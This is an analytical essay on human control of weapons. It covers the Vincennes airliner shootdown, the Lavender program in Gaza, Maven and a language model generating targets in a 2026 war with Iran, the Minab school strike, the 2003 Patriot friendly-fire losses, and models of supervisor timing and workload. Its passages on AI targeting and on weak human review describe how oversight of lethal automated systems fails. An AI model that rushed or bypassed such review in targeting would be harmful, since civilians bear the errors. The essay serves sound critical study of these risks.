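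The crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 largely because of a radio code. Aircraft carry transponders that reply to radar signals with a number, and the airliner was sending only 6760, in a mode any aircraft can use. An identification operator saw a different number in a military mode, one that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the operator had selected the airliner as it took off and then left his equipment reading signals from the area of the airfield for almost ninety seconds. The code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. One officer told Rogers that the contact was possibly a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged him, but the crew kept identifying it as an F-14.

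The altitude mistake is stranger, because the airliner never descended and the crew's own radio warnings to it mentioned 4,000 feet, then 7,000, then 10,000. Even so, the operator who compiled the tactical picture began announcing over an internal circuit that it was descending. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time, but the small read-outs on individual consoles could. His air-warfare adviser had one directly in front of him but passed the report on without checking it.

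Fogarty thought the operator might have confused altitude with range, which really was falling. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts information that does not fit. On the *Sides*, a nearby frigate, one crew member took the same aircraft for a pilgrimage flight, and an officer judged that it was not a threat.

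Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Meanwhile, he was also directing the fight with the gunboats, one of his guns was jammed, and the ship was turning so hard that books and equipment fell off the consoles. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, judged that Rogers actually had less than a minute to decide.

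The US Department of Defense report found no negligence, and Crist and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, both endorsed the decision to fire. They disagreed about how much the last report of a rapid descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was flying towards the ship from a partly military airfield and did not answer, and an attacker could still have struck from 13,000 feet. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that Crowe himself had at first announced that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in the ship's computers.

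Crowe may well be right that a correct altitude would have left Rogers in doubt. The crew's instructions for cases of doubt therefore matter. Regional directives required US ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", guidance that Crist ordered his staff to correct. Protocol I, which did not bind the United States, presumes the opposite. Rogers had to approve the attack, and no missile could leave the *Vincennes* until he acted, but attacking had become close to the default. The crew had announced that they would fire unless the aircraft turned away, so its silence counted against it. Yet the pilot was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing.

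### Lavender in Gaza

On the *Vincennes*, crew members misreported data that a machine had recorded correctly. The accounts from Gaza describe officers approving a machine's proposals without checking them.

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a program that marked people as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officials, according to GZERO Media's *Israel's Lavender*. They spoke anonymously, and +972 shared their accounts with the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) reported, so the Guardian's coverage is not fully independent confirmation.

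According to the investigation, as quoted by Longreads (2024), during the first stage of the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. It did not require them to check thoroughly why the program had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said that people normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man. They did this knowing that the program made what the army regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

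Nover repeats the Guardian's figure of 37,000 potential targets in *Israel's lethal AI*. At twenty seconds each, one officer could review all of them in about 206 hours. If the error rate held across the whole list, roughly 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. The estimate of 3,700 is quite uncertain because the quoted passage does not explain how the army measured errors or whether the rate came from a representative sample.

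Checking that a target is male does very little to ensure distinction, which requires telling fighters from civilians. It would catch the program marking a woman, but not mistaking a civilian man for a fighter. If the account is accurate, the approval added almost nothing to Lavender's own accuracy. Twenty seconds is also very little time to consider who else might be in the building.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute this account. They did not deny that Lavender exists, but they say its output is only advisory and people make the key targeting decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). In a statement quoted in The Conversation, they say analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. They also reject "outright" the claim that their AI tools serve a policy of killing tens of thousands of people, according to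 Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024).

The two accounts may be partly compatible, since the IDF statement sets out what analysts have to do, while the anonymous officials describe what they say happened. Tired or hurried officers can ignore a sound rule. But the officials also say that the army did not require a thorough check, which contradicts the IDF. Resolving this contradiction would require the orders from those weeks, or logs that show how long officers spent on each file. The Conversation also cites an earlier Middle East Eye report in which an Israeli intelligence source said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". This agrees with the +972 account, but it comes from another unnamed source.

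On either account, Lavender was a decision-support system with a human in the loop.

### Maven in the Iran war

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon experiment to help analysts search drone footage. It has since grown into a system for targeting and managing battles, with the data company Palantir as its main contractor, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The Maven Smart System combines satellite images, other surveillance and data on troop positions. When someone spots a threat, the system can match the target with available weapons and present a commander with options.

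The United States used Maven in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), two sources told the Washington Post that during the preparations Maven and Anthropic's language model Claude had generated hundreds of possible targets with exact coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports roughly 1,000 suggested targets on the first day. The two articles seem to agree that the software proposed targets, but they do not establish how many of its proposals led to strikes.

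*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports more than 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first figure averages one target every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long each approval took, because staff had prepared many of the targets before the war and different officers could review files in parallel. Nobody has published an approval time for Maven comparable to the twenty seconds that +972's source gave for Lavender. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed, and that the people behind them might be unable to keep up.

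The Pentagon says a person decides on each attack. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a statement republished by NDTV, that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, has also said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. These statements can be true even if software drew up much of the target list, provided that "select" means making the final decision.

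#### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, so the fullest accounts come from officials who described it to Bloomberg. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, they said the strike killed 123 children and that the causes included faulty intelligence, old imagery and heavy dependence on AI. A UN-backed fact-finding mission put the death toll at more than 150.

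The site had once belonged to a military compound, and the database that US forces used for targeting still listed it as one. Satellite images had shown changes for almost a decade, including separating walls, new entrances and a playground. An analyst noted some of these changes as early as 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder.

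US procedure also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is unclear whether anyone carried it out for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

There is no public finding that Maven or any other software chose the school. The officials said that some personnel at US Central Command had relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, these personnel relied on Maven for a check that Palantir says was not its responsibility. The officials also blamed cuts in civilian-protection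 staff and the order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets.

Whoever approved the strike was considering a specific target, as the approver of a human-in-the-loop attack should, but the information about it was years out of date. Being able to redirect the missiles in flight would have helped only if someone had learned in time that the building was a school. Human approval also did not settle whether the strike was lawful. In a non-binding report, the UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in this strike and in another at Lamerd.

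Better software could plausibly have made the approval safer. A program that compared each target with public maps might have detected a school and sent the file back to a person. Some targeting experts want such checks, and a source told Bloomberg that Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Such checks would probably help prevent errors like the one at Minab, as long as officers did not treat the absence of a warning as verification.

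#### When software also interprets the evidence

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. NDTV reports that the document describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions, and envisions future systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". It also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. An officer who approves a target proposed by software is in the loop in the usual sense, but may not be under the doctrine's definition, which depends on who initiates the action.

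Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, thinks this shift can make human judgement ineffectual when it involves agents built on large language models, which can plan their own steps and use other tools. Suppose a commander asks such an agent which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent may decide which cameras to consult, how far to trust each one, what to make of conflicting reports and when it has enough evidence to answer. The commander then approves or rejects a conclusion without having taken part in any of those choices. Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have gone in using agents this way. She objects to using them to combine data and manage battles where the result may be lethal, but not to every use of them.

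Commanders have always depended on other people's interpretations. Rogers never saw the airliner's altitude himself and acted on a summary that had passed through at least two members of his crew. Software in their place might have given him the correct figure. But the *Vincennes* also had the altitude on a console a short distance away, where his adviser could have checked it in a second or two. An officer who receives an agent's answer about the trucks can make a similar check only if the system still shows the original reports, including the ones it did not use.

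## Human-on-the-loop weapons: a person supervises and can stop the attack

A human-on-the-loop weapon selects a target and fires unless its supervisor notices in time that the target is wrong and stops the attack. The weapon does not pause for the supervisor to check the target, whereas an officer who asks a software agent which truck to strike can take time to check the answer. Armed forces accept this mainly for defence against missiles and shells, which arrive too quickly for a commander and a lawyer to discuss each one. Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, is among the best-documented examples, partly because it shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

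### How a crew supervises a Patriot battery

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station in a van, from which two people directed its fire in 2003. Much of the outcome depends on decisions that other people make before the crew switch the system on. Engineers program the criteria that the computer uses to sort objects into aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Commanders issue rules of engagement that set out which of these the crew may attack without asking a higher headquarters. The crew of a ship's close-in gun set similar limits, such as how fast an object must be moving before the gun reacts and which directions it must never fire in because part of the ship is in the way.

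To activate a Patriot battery, the crew must put the computer into automatic mode and bring the launchers to ready. While the launchers are on standby, the computer can classify an object and choose it as a target, but no missile launches. Whichever setting is made last activates the weapon, so someone who has forgotten that the other is already in place can activate it by accident.

Once the radar detects an object, the computer compares its speed, height and course with the programmed criteria. It also sends a coded radio query, known as IFF (identification friend or foe), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot can distinguish several kinds of missile and predict where each will land. The computer can use that prediction to rank threats, placing a missile heading for a headquarters ahead of one that will fall in empty desert.

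The supervisor sees the result as symbols on a screen. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes digital maps of the sky on which icons for friend, foe or unknown move about, much as in an air-traffic control room. The icons show the computer's conclusions but not the evidence for them. A supervisor who doubts a conclusion has to look up the object's speed and height, check whether it answered the IFF query, and ask headquarters what other radars are detecting.

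In automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires unless the operator halts the engagement, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot and similar systems for the US Army for more than 35 years, thinks the main problem with the automatic mode is that it is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". Operators can stop it, but they have few ways to influence its choices while it runs.

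After an attack, investigators need a log that records the mode, each classification and any change to it, what the screen showed, and which buttons the crew pressed. The *Vincennes* had taped this kind of data, so the inquiry could establish that the airliner had never descended. But for the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that there was often too little data to determine exactly what had failed.

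When a weapon can fire without a person's approval, even a complete log doesn't show whether the supervisor checked the target. An approval, such as turning a key, leaves a record that an investigator can date to the second. A supervisor who studied the target and agreed with the computer leaves no such record, and neither does one who wasn't watching. To know whether its supervisors are checking targets, a force would have to record something more, such as which data they called up before the weapon fired.

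### Weapons that switch between approval and automatic fire

The same Patriot battery can also be a human-in-the-loop weapon. In semi-automatic mode, it launches nothing until an operator authorises the engagement. Crews can switch between human-on-the-loop and human-in-the-loop operation by changing a setting, which also changes the weapon's legal category, although the radar, missiles and people stay the same.

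Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the early 1970s. Safeguard's designers built it to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where a very high tolerance for risk made sense. Patriot operates much lower, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar tracks. Hawley calls its automatic logic "brittle", meaning that it works badly in unusual or unclear situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because engagements of Iraqi Scud missiles were too complex and too short for people to direct step by step. Hawley thinks the apparent success of those engagements led the Army to trust the automatic mode far more than it should have.

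Aegis, the combat system on the *Vincennes*, also has several modes. In the most automatic mode, the ship fires at anything that fits rules the crew entered beforehand, such as rules about speed, height and direction, unless someone intervenes. In the other modes, a person has to act before a missile launches, as Captain Rogers did when he turned his firing key in 1988.

Whether the automatic mode is more dangerous for civilians depends on its rules. A rule written only for missiles that skim the sea would probably not have applied to an airliner climbing through 12,000 feet. Rogers's crew persuaded themselves that the airliner was an attacking fighter. Under a broad rule covering any unidentified aircraft approaching from Iran, the system might have shot it down sooner.

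Crews also have to remember which mode the weapon is in. If it is in automatic mode and an operator who is unsure of a target waits, believing that the weapon needs his approval, the attack will go ahead.

#### The SGR-A1 sentry gun

Whether South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun has an automatic mode is disputed. Samsung Techwin, now Hanwha Aerospace, developed it with Korea University to take over guard duty along the demilitarised zone, the 250-kilometre strip between the two Koreas. Its cameras can detect a person about four kilometres away by day and two by night. The gun treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy, asks for an access code and checks the reply by voice recognition. If the person does not give the code within a short time, the gun can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use a more lethal weapon. An operator can override it and talk to the person through a microphone and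 loudspeaker.

A 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University said that a soldier could fire the gun, or the robot could fire it by itself in a fully automatic mode. Several large news organisations described it similarly. Samsung Techwin denied this in 2010, when its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Both claims could be partly right if engineers built an automatic mode that the army's version leaves out or locks. The project is highly classified, so outsiders don't know how many guns South Korea has deployed or how it has set them.

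The answer matters because the gun's default reverses Protocol I's presumption of civilian status. A defector walking south would not know the access code. The gun could not fire at the defector without a soldier's approval if each shot requires it, but if the gun can fire by itself, the soldier has to recognise the defector and override the gun before it fires.

### What a supervisor can add to distinction

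No assessment made at activation can foresee everything, and a supervisor gives the force a way to correct it while the weapon is running.

Suppose a gun is protecting a base against rockets, and the base hospital learns by telephone that a medical helicopter will land in ten minutes. The crew had no reason to expect a helicopter when they activated the gun that morning. A supervisor who hears about it can take the gun out of automatic mode until the helicopter has landed. The gun's radar could not have supplied this information. Much of a supervisor's value probably comes from learning such facts through channels the weapon does not have.

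A supervisor can also stop an attack on an object that the computer has misclassified, and does not always need to know what the object is to do so. If the symbol on the screen indicates a missile, but the object is slowing down or turning, a pause of a few seconds may be enough for the computer to correct the classification. Whether the supervisor has time for this pause depends heavily on the weapon.

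If the veto comes too late for one target, the supervisor can still switch the weapon off before it attacks another. This is more useful with an automatic weapon than with one person who has made a mistake, because a fault in the target profile causes the same error whenever a similar object appears. A supervisor who realizes after the first shot that the weapon is reacting to civilian aircraft can limit the harm to one aircraft.

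Even stopping after the first mistake can be difficult. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18 fighters over the Red Sea, as Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts. The first missile hit its target, and the crew ejected. The second missed. The ship had also targeted a third fighter but did not fire. Navy investigators concluded that the captain had a poor grasp of what was happening around him and that his team were unable to help him regain it. Whatever mode the ship was in, the crew had the power to stop the attack but did not use it in time. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, they ignored or did not hear calls for a ceasefire, and did not carry out some of the procedures meant to stop such an engagement.

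### Where armed forces use supervised weapons now

The 2026 edition of the ICRC's position paper states that operators supervise almost all AWS in real time. The claim seems to be about the kinds of AWS that armed forces operate, with mines as the large exception. It cannot be a count of individual weapons, because the ICRC classes mines as AWS and nobody supervises a buried mine. The ICRC gives no figures for the claim, and its source for supervised guns is a 2015 working paper. The claim seems sound for established defensive systems but may be less accurate for the drones and munitions of the past few years.

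The ICRC also says that armed forces typically use these weapons against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. It adds that many of the weapons are fixed in place, and that most operate only where no civilians are present or where the force has put up barriers to keep civilians out.

Each of these conditions makes the supervisor's job easier. A crew that stays at one site learns what normal traffic looks like there and is more likely to notice something odd. Few civilian objects fly like an incoming missile, so the computer makes fewer mistakes for the crew to catch. If civilians are absent, a mistake the crew misses is less likely to kill one. The remaining errors may be rare enough for one person to handle.

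Boulanin and colleagues argue that human control over an autonomous weapon requires combining limits on its targets and on how long and where it operates, limits on its surroundings, and supervision by a person who can intervene. On this view, the good record of supervised defensive guns is not evidence that supervision would work equally well in a city, because most of the protection may come from the limits on the weapons and their surroundings. US policy exempts supervised systems that defend ships and bases from the senior review it requires for many other autonomous weapons.

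The ICRC does not regard present practice as fully adequate and warns that the conditions are weakening. It points to the rapid introduction of AI into targeting, to swarms, and to loitering munitions that attack rather than defend and may face a wider range of targets. It wants a treaty that would limit autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature and to places without civilians, and require effective supervision and timely intervention. A weapon can lose these conditions one at a time while someone still sits at the console, and its operators could still call it supervised.

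### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries in Iraq and Kuwait met some of these conditions. Their targets were missiles, and the crews knew that friendly aircraft might be near. But the batteries had moved into new positions for the war, and the airspace was busy. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the thirty-day campaign, compared with nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged.

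Shooting down an ally by mistake does not breach the principle of distinction, which protects civilians. The incidents are still good evidence about supervision, because the batteries mistook aircraft for missiles and might have made the same error with an airliner on a similar path.

#### The British Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The aircraft was the second of a pair and had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

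The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared that indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, received no answer, and launched in self-defence.

The board of inquiry found faults at almost every step before that moment. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, and the Tornado met them as it started its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the crew got no warning of it. The aircraft might have identified itself by a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded that code into the battery's equipment.

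The crew's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that the weapon chose its own targets. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

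It is not entirely clear whether these soldiers were in the loop or on it. According to the British account, the crew launched the missile, which sounds like approval. But the Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operation in the war as "largely automatic", and Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on the automatic mode. Even if the crew did approve the launch, they had little information beyond a symbol and an unanswered query, so their approval would have added little to the computer's assessment.

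Accounts also conflict on how long the crew had to decide. The British inquiry says about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different intervals, but the British one probably deserves more weight, since it comes from the inquiry itself and Hawley mentions his only in passing. The inquiry board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

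US Central Command also investigated. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent, and its officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The British board agreed that the crew had obeyed their rules of engagement, but it listed those rules, the classification criteria and the training among the causes, so a crew could follow their orders and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

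#### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had the launchers put on standby to allow a second check before any battery fired, but left the computers in automatic mode. This arrangement failed ten days later, on 2 April, when a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying back to his ship after passing near Karbala.

According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command concluded that two batteries and a command centre had mistaken White's F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Each one's report made the others more confident. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

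In Hawley's account, however, there was no missile, only a false track that electromagnetic interference had produced on the radar. The officer in charge at the command centre wanted to prepare to fire and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to search for the supposed missile and detected the F/A-18 instead.

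The official summary may be closer to Hawley's version than the Post's report suggests. According to the summary, as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", which is not obviously an order to shoot. If Hawley is right, the officer activated an autonomous weapon while believing he still had a decision to make. The agreement between the two batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same kind of interference could have misled both.

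The missile could still be aborted in flight, but only if someone realised what had happened. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the evidence looked clear only in hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

#### Training and recommendations

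US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in the war, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The two mistakes amount to almost one in every five engagements, though only about one for every 20,000 of the 41,000 flights. A supervisor faces an error rate much closer to one in five, because he has to decide about the few objects that the computer identifies as targets, not about all the aircraft that it correctly leaves alone.

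According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot's fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had declined. The Army's board of inquiry, which Hawley quotes, criticised training that stressed "rote drills" over judgement and called Patriot too lethal for crews trained to "such a limited standard". The Army had also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

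The British board of inquiry and the commander who reviewed its work recommended that every aircraft confirm by radio after take-off that its IFF was working, that pilots get a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, and that route planners coordinate more closely with the people running operations. The Defense Science Board called for safe corridors for returning aircraft and better links between air-defence systems. It also wanted operators to have more control over what a battery does, which would require new software, displays and training.

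The most immediate change came from the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field. It took away their authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This put a human back in the loop, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a battery to ask permission. He thinks the decision took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky no more Iraqi missiles came.

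Longer-term reforms had mixed results. The Army tested a larger battalion command post after concluding that two people in a van were no longer enough, and it began teaching crews how to question the computer's classifications. But in a 2006 test of new software, crews shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes continued whenever a test departed from the script, and that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training.

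### A radar beside a clinic

Patriot's intended targets are missiles, which remain lawful targets wherever they fly. When a weapon searches for targets on the ground, an attack may have become unlawful because of what is next to the target, even if the target is the one the commander intended.

Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition to spend thirty minutes searching an area for air-defence radars. The munition detects radars by their radio signals and carries a small camera. At launch, the only known radar is in open fields. Twelve minutes later, the enemy switches the radar off, tows it into a village and parks it beside a clinic.

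| Minute | What happens | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The munition starts to search | The approver has nothing to decide yet | The supervisor can already end or restrict the search |
| 12 | The radar arrives at the clinic, switched off | The munition detects nothing, but a separate drone may show the move | The same, and the supervisor can bar attacks near the clinic |
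| 18 | The radar switches on and the munition detects it | The approver receives the signal type, the position and a picture | The supervisor receives the same data and a notice that the attack will follow |
| 19 | The munition is in position | It keeps circling until someone approves | It dives unless someone has stopped it |
| 30 | The search ends | Without approval, the radar has survived | After a veto, the radar has survived; otherwise the munition has hit it |

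Both people may see the same thing. The radio signal is the same beside a clinic as in a field, so it still fits the target profile, and the camera may show only a building's roof. Either person would probably need a map that marks the clinic, or someone who knows the village, to recognise it.

The radar, like the rocket launcher beside the bus, is still a military objective, so recognising the clinic does not settle whether the attack would be lawful. The enemy may have broken the law by parking the radar there, but under Article 51(8) of Protocol I the attacker still has its own duties towards civilians. Someone has to judge whether the attack would be disproportionate, and whether waiting for the radar to move or using a smaller warhead would achieve the same result.

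The approver has until the end of the search to make this judgement, but the supervisor has only until the munition has dived too far to turn away, unless he stops the attack first and judges afterwards. A good supervisor would probably do that, because he can let the munition resume its search but can't undo a strike.

Supervision has the clearest advantage at minute 12. If a drone shows the radar being towed into the village, the supervisor can put the area around the clinic off limits six minutes before the munition detects anything. The approver could learn this at the same time, but does not need to act until the request arrives. Supervision therefore offers an earlier chance to act, but relies on the supervisor taking it.

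If the approver does nothing, the munition circles until the search ends, then lands or destroys itself, depending on its design. The clinic is unharmed, but the radar also survives and may help shoot down an aircraft, killing people aboard. If the supervisor does nothing, the munition strikes the radar and may harm the clinic, even though no one has considered whether the attack is still lawful. A failed data link could have the same result.

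A commander can use different arrangements in different parts of the search area. She could let the munition attack by itself in the open fields but require approval for any attack within 500 metres of a clinic, school or house on the map. The approval requirement would cover the clinic in this example even if the supervisor had fallen asleep, but not a clinic that had opened in a tent the week before and that nobody had yet added to the map.

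## Whether there is time and a working link to intervene

In the clinic example, the supervisor had about a minute between the notice of an attack and the munition's dive. He could protect the clinic only if he recognised it and decided to intervene within that minute, and if his command reached the munition while it could still turn away.

### How much time a veto needs

A veto can prevent a wrong attack only if this condition holds:

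time available > time to notice + understand + decide + transmit + stop

The available time starts when the supervisor's equipment first shows that something may be wrong. It ends at the last moment a command can still prevent the harm, usually some time before impact. In that time the supervisor has to notice the warning, work out what the object is and what is near it, and decide whether to intervene. The command then has to travel to the weapon, and the weapon has to respond.

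Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, say that a power to intervene is meaningful only if the system leaves the operator enough time to understand the information and decide. The command must then reach the weapon and the weapon must respond, and these steps are easier to overlook because they require no thought. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, simulated drones defending a coast against other drones. A drone approaching an obstacle at 5 metres per second needed about 4 metres to stop once its safety system had intervened. A diving munition is much faster, so it needs far more room.

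In an example with invented times, a ship's radar detects an object 20 kilometres away, and the ship's automatic defences classify it as a missile. The supervisor takes 10 seconds to notice the alert, 15 to understand it and 8 to decide. The equipment takes 2 seconds to transmit the supervisor's command and 2 to stop the engagement, which makes 37 seconds in all.

| Speed of the object | Time until it reaches the ship | Result of a 37-second veto |
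|---|---|---|
| 300 metres per second | About 67 seconds | In time, with 30 seconds to spare |
| 900 metres per second | About 22 seconds | 15 seconds too late |

Even the first result overstates the time available, because the ship has to fire before the object arrives. If the supervisor's last chance to stop the shot comes when the object is 10 kilometres away, he has only 33 seconds for the slower object and misses that one too. The radar would have to detect the faster object more than 33 kilometres away to give him 37 seconds.

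He could save time by stopping the engagement first and investigating afterwards. Without the 23 seconds for understanding and deciding, he needs only 14, which is quick enough for either object in the table. But this would also stop the defences from firing at real missiles.

### What a veto achieves and what it costs

Suppose that, if nobody intervened, a weapon would carry out 1,000 engagements, 20 of them wrong. The supervisor notices a problem in 60 per cent of the wrong ones, which is 12, and acts in time on 70 per cent of those. On average he stops 8.4 wrong engagements, and the other 11.6, more than half, go ahead. These rates are also invented, but neither is especially pessimistic.

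Faster equipment would help only with the 3.6 errors that the operator notices too late. He would still fail to stop the 8 he never notices, whether because of boredom, trust in the machine or a poor display.

He also stops some correct engagements. If he stops 5 per cent of the 980 correct ones, that is 49, or nearly six for every wrong one he stops. A mistaken veto may lose only a few minutes with a loitering munition, but when a gun is defending a ship, each of the 49 could be a missile that gets through.

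If the weapon instead needed approval for each attack, an operator who noticed the same 12 errors could stop them all, however long he took. But if he were also too slow to approve 30 per cent of the correct attacks, the weapon would fail to engage 294 lawful targets. A force searching for parked vehicles might accept those missed targets, but a ship's crew under missile attack could not.

### One supervisor for several weapons

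So far the supervisor has had only one weapon to watch. Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can manage with a measure called fan-out, which Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, trace to work by Olsen and Goodrich two decades earlier:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If a loitering munition can search unattended for 300 seconds and each check takes 30 seconds, the fan-out, or the number of munitions one supervisor can handle, is 300 ÷ 30 + 1, or 11. After checking one munition, the supervisor has time to check ten others before the first needs checking again.

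The formula assumes that the machines are identical, that switching between them takes no time, and that they need attention one after another. It also assumes that a neglected machine's performance declines gradually. This fits a robot mapping a building, which works a little less well if its operator is late, but not a munition, which may attack a clinic during the same delay.

The assumption that munitions will alert the supervisor one at a time fails easily. Suppose each munition sends an alert 40 seconds before the last moment to abort, and the supervisor needs 30 seconds to check it. If two alerts arrive together, he finishes the second check after 60 seconds, which is 20 seconds too late, so alerts must arrive at least 20 seconds apart. If each of the eleven munitions finds one target at a random moment in a thirty-minute search, the chance that at least two alerts arrive less than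 20 seconds apart is 1 − (1 − 10 × 20 ÷ 1,800)^11, or about 73 per cent. In a real attack the chance may well be higher, because an enemy tends to switch on several radars at once when aircraft approach.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) draws a similar distinction for robots that learn manual tasks. Extrapolating from measurements of single robots, it estimates that ten would occupy a shared operator for 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. It cautions that these averages do not limit how many alerts can occur at once or how long a robot might wait, and proposes pausing any robot that is waiting for help. Human-in-the-loop munitions can wait in this way, unlike human-on-the-loop munitions.

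#### What trials with swarms have found

Early experiments gave low estimates of how many robots one operator can manage, a measure known as fan-out. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 1.66 for a robot that could not plan for itself and 2.30 for one that could. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes simulations by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. It also notes that the limit depends on the task and that some tasks have no such plateau.

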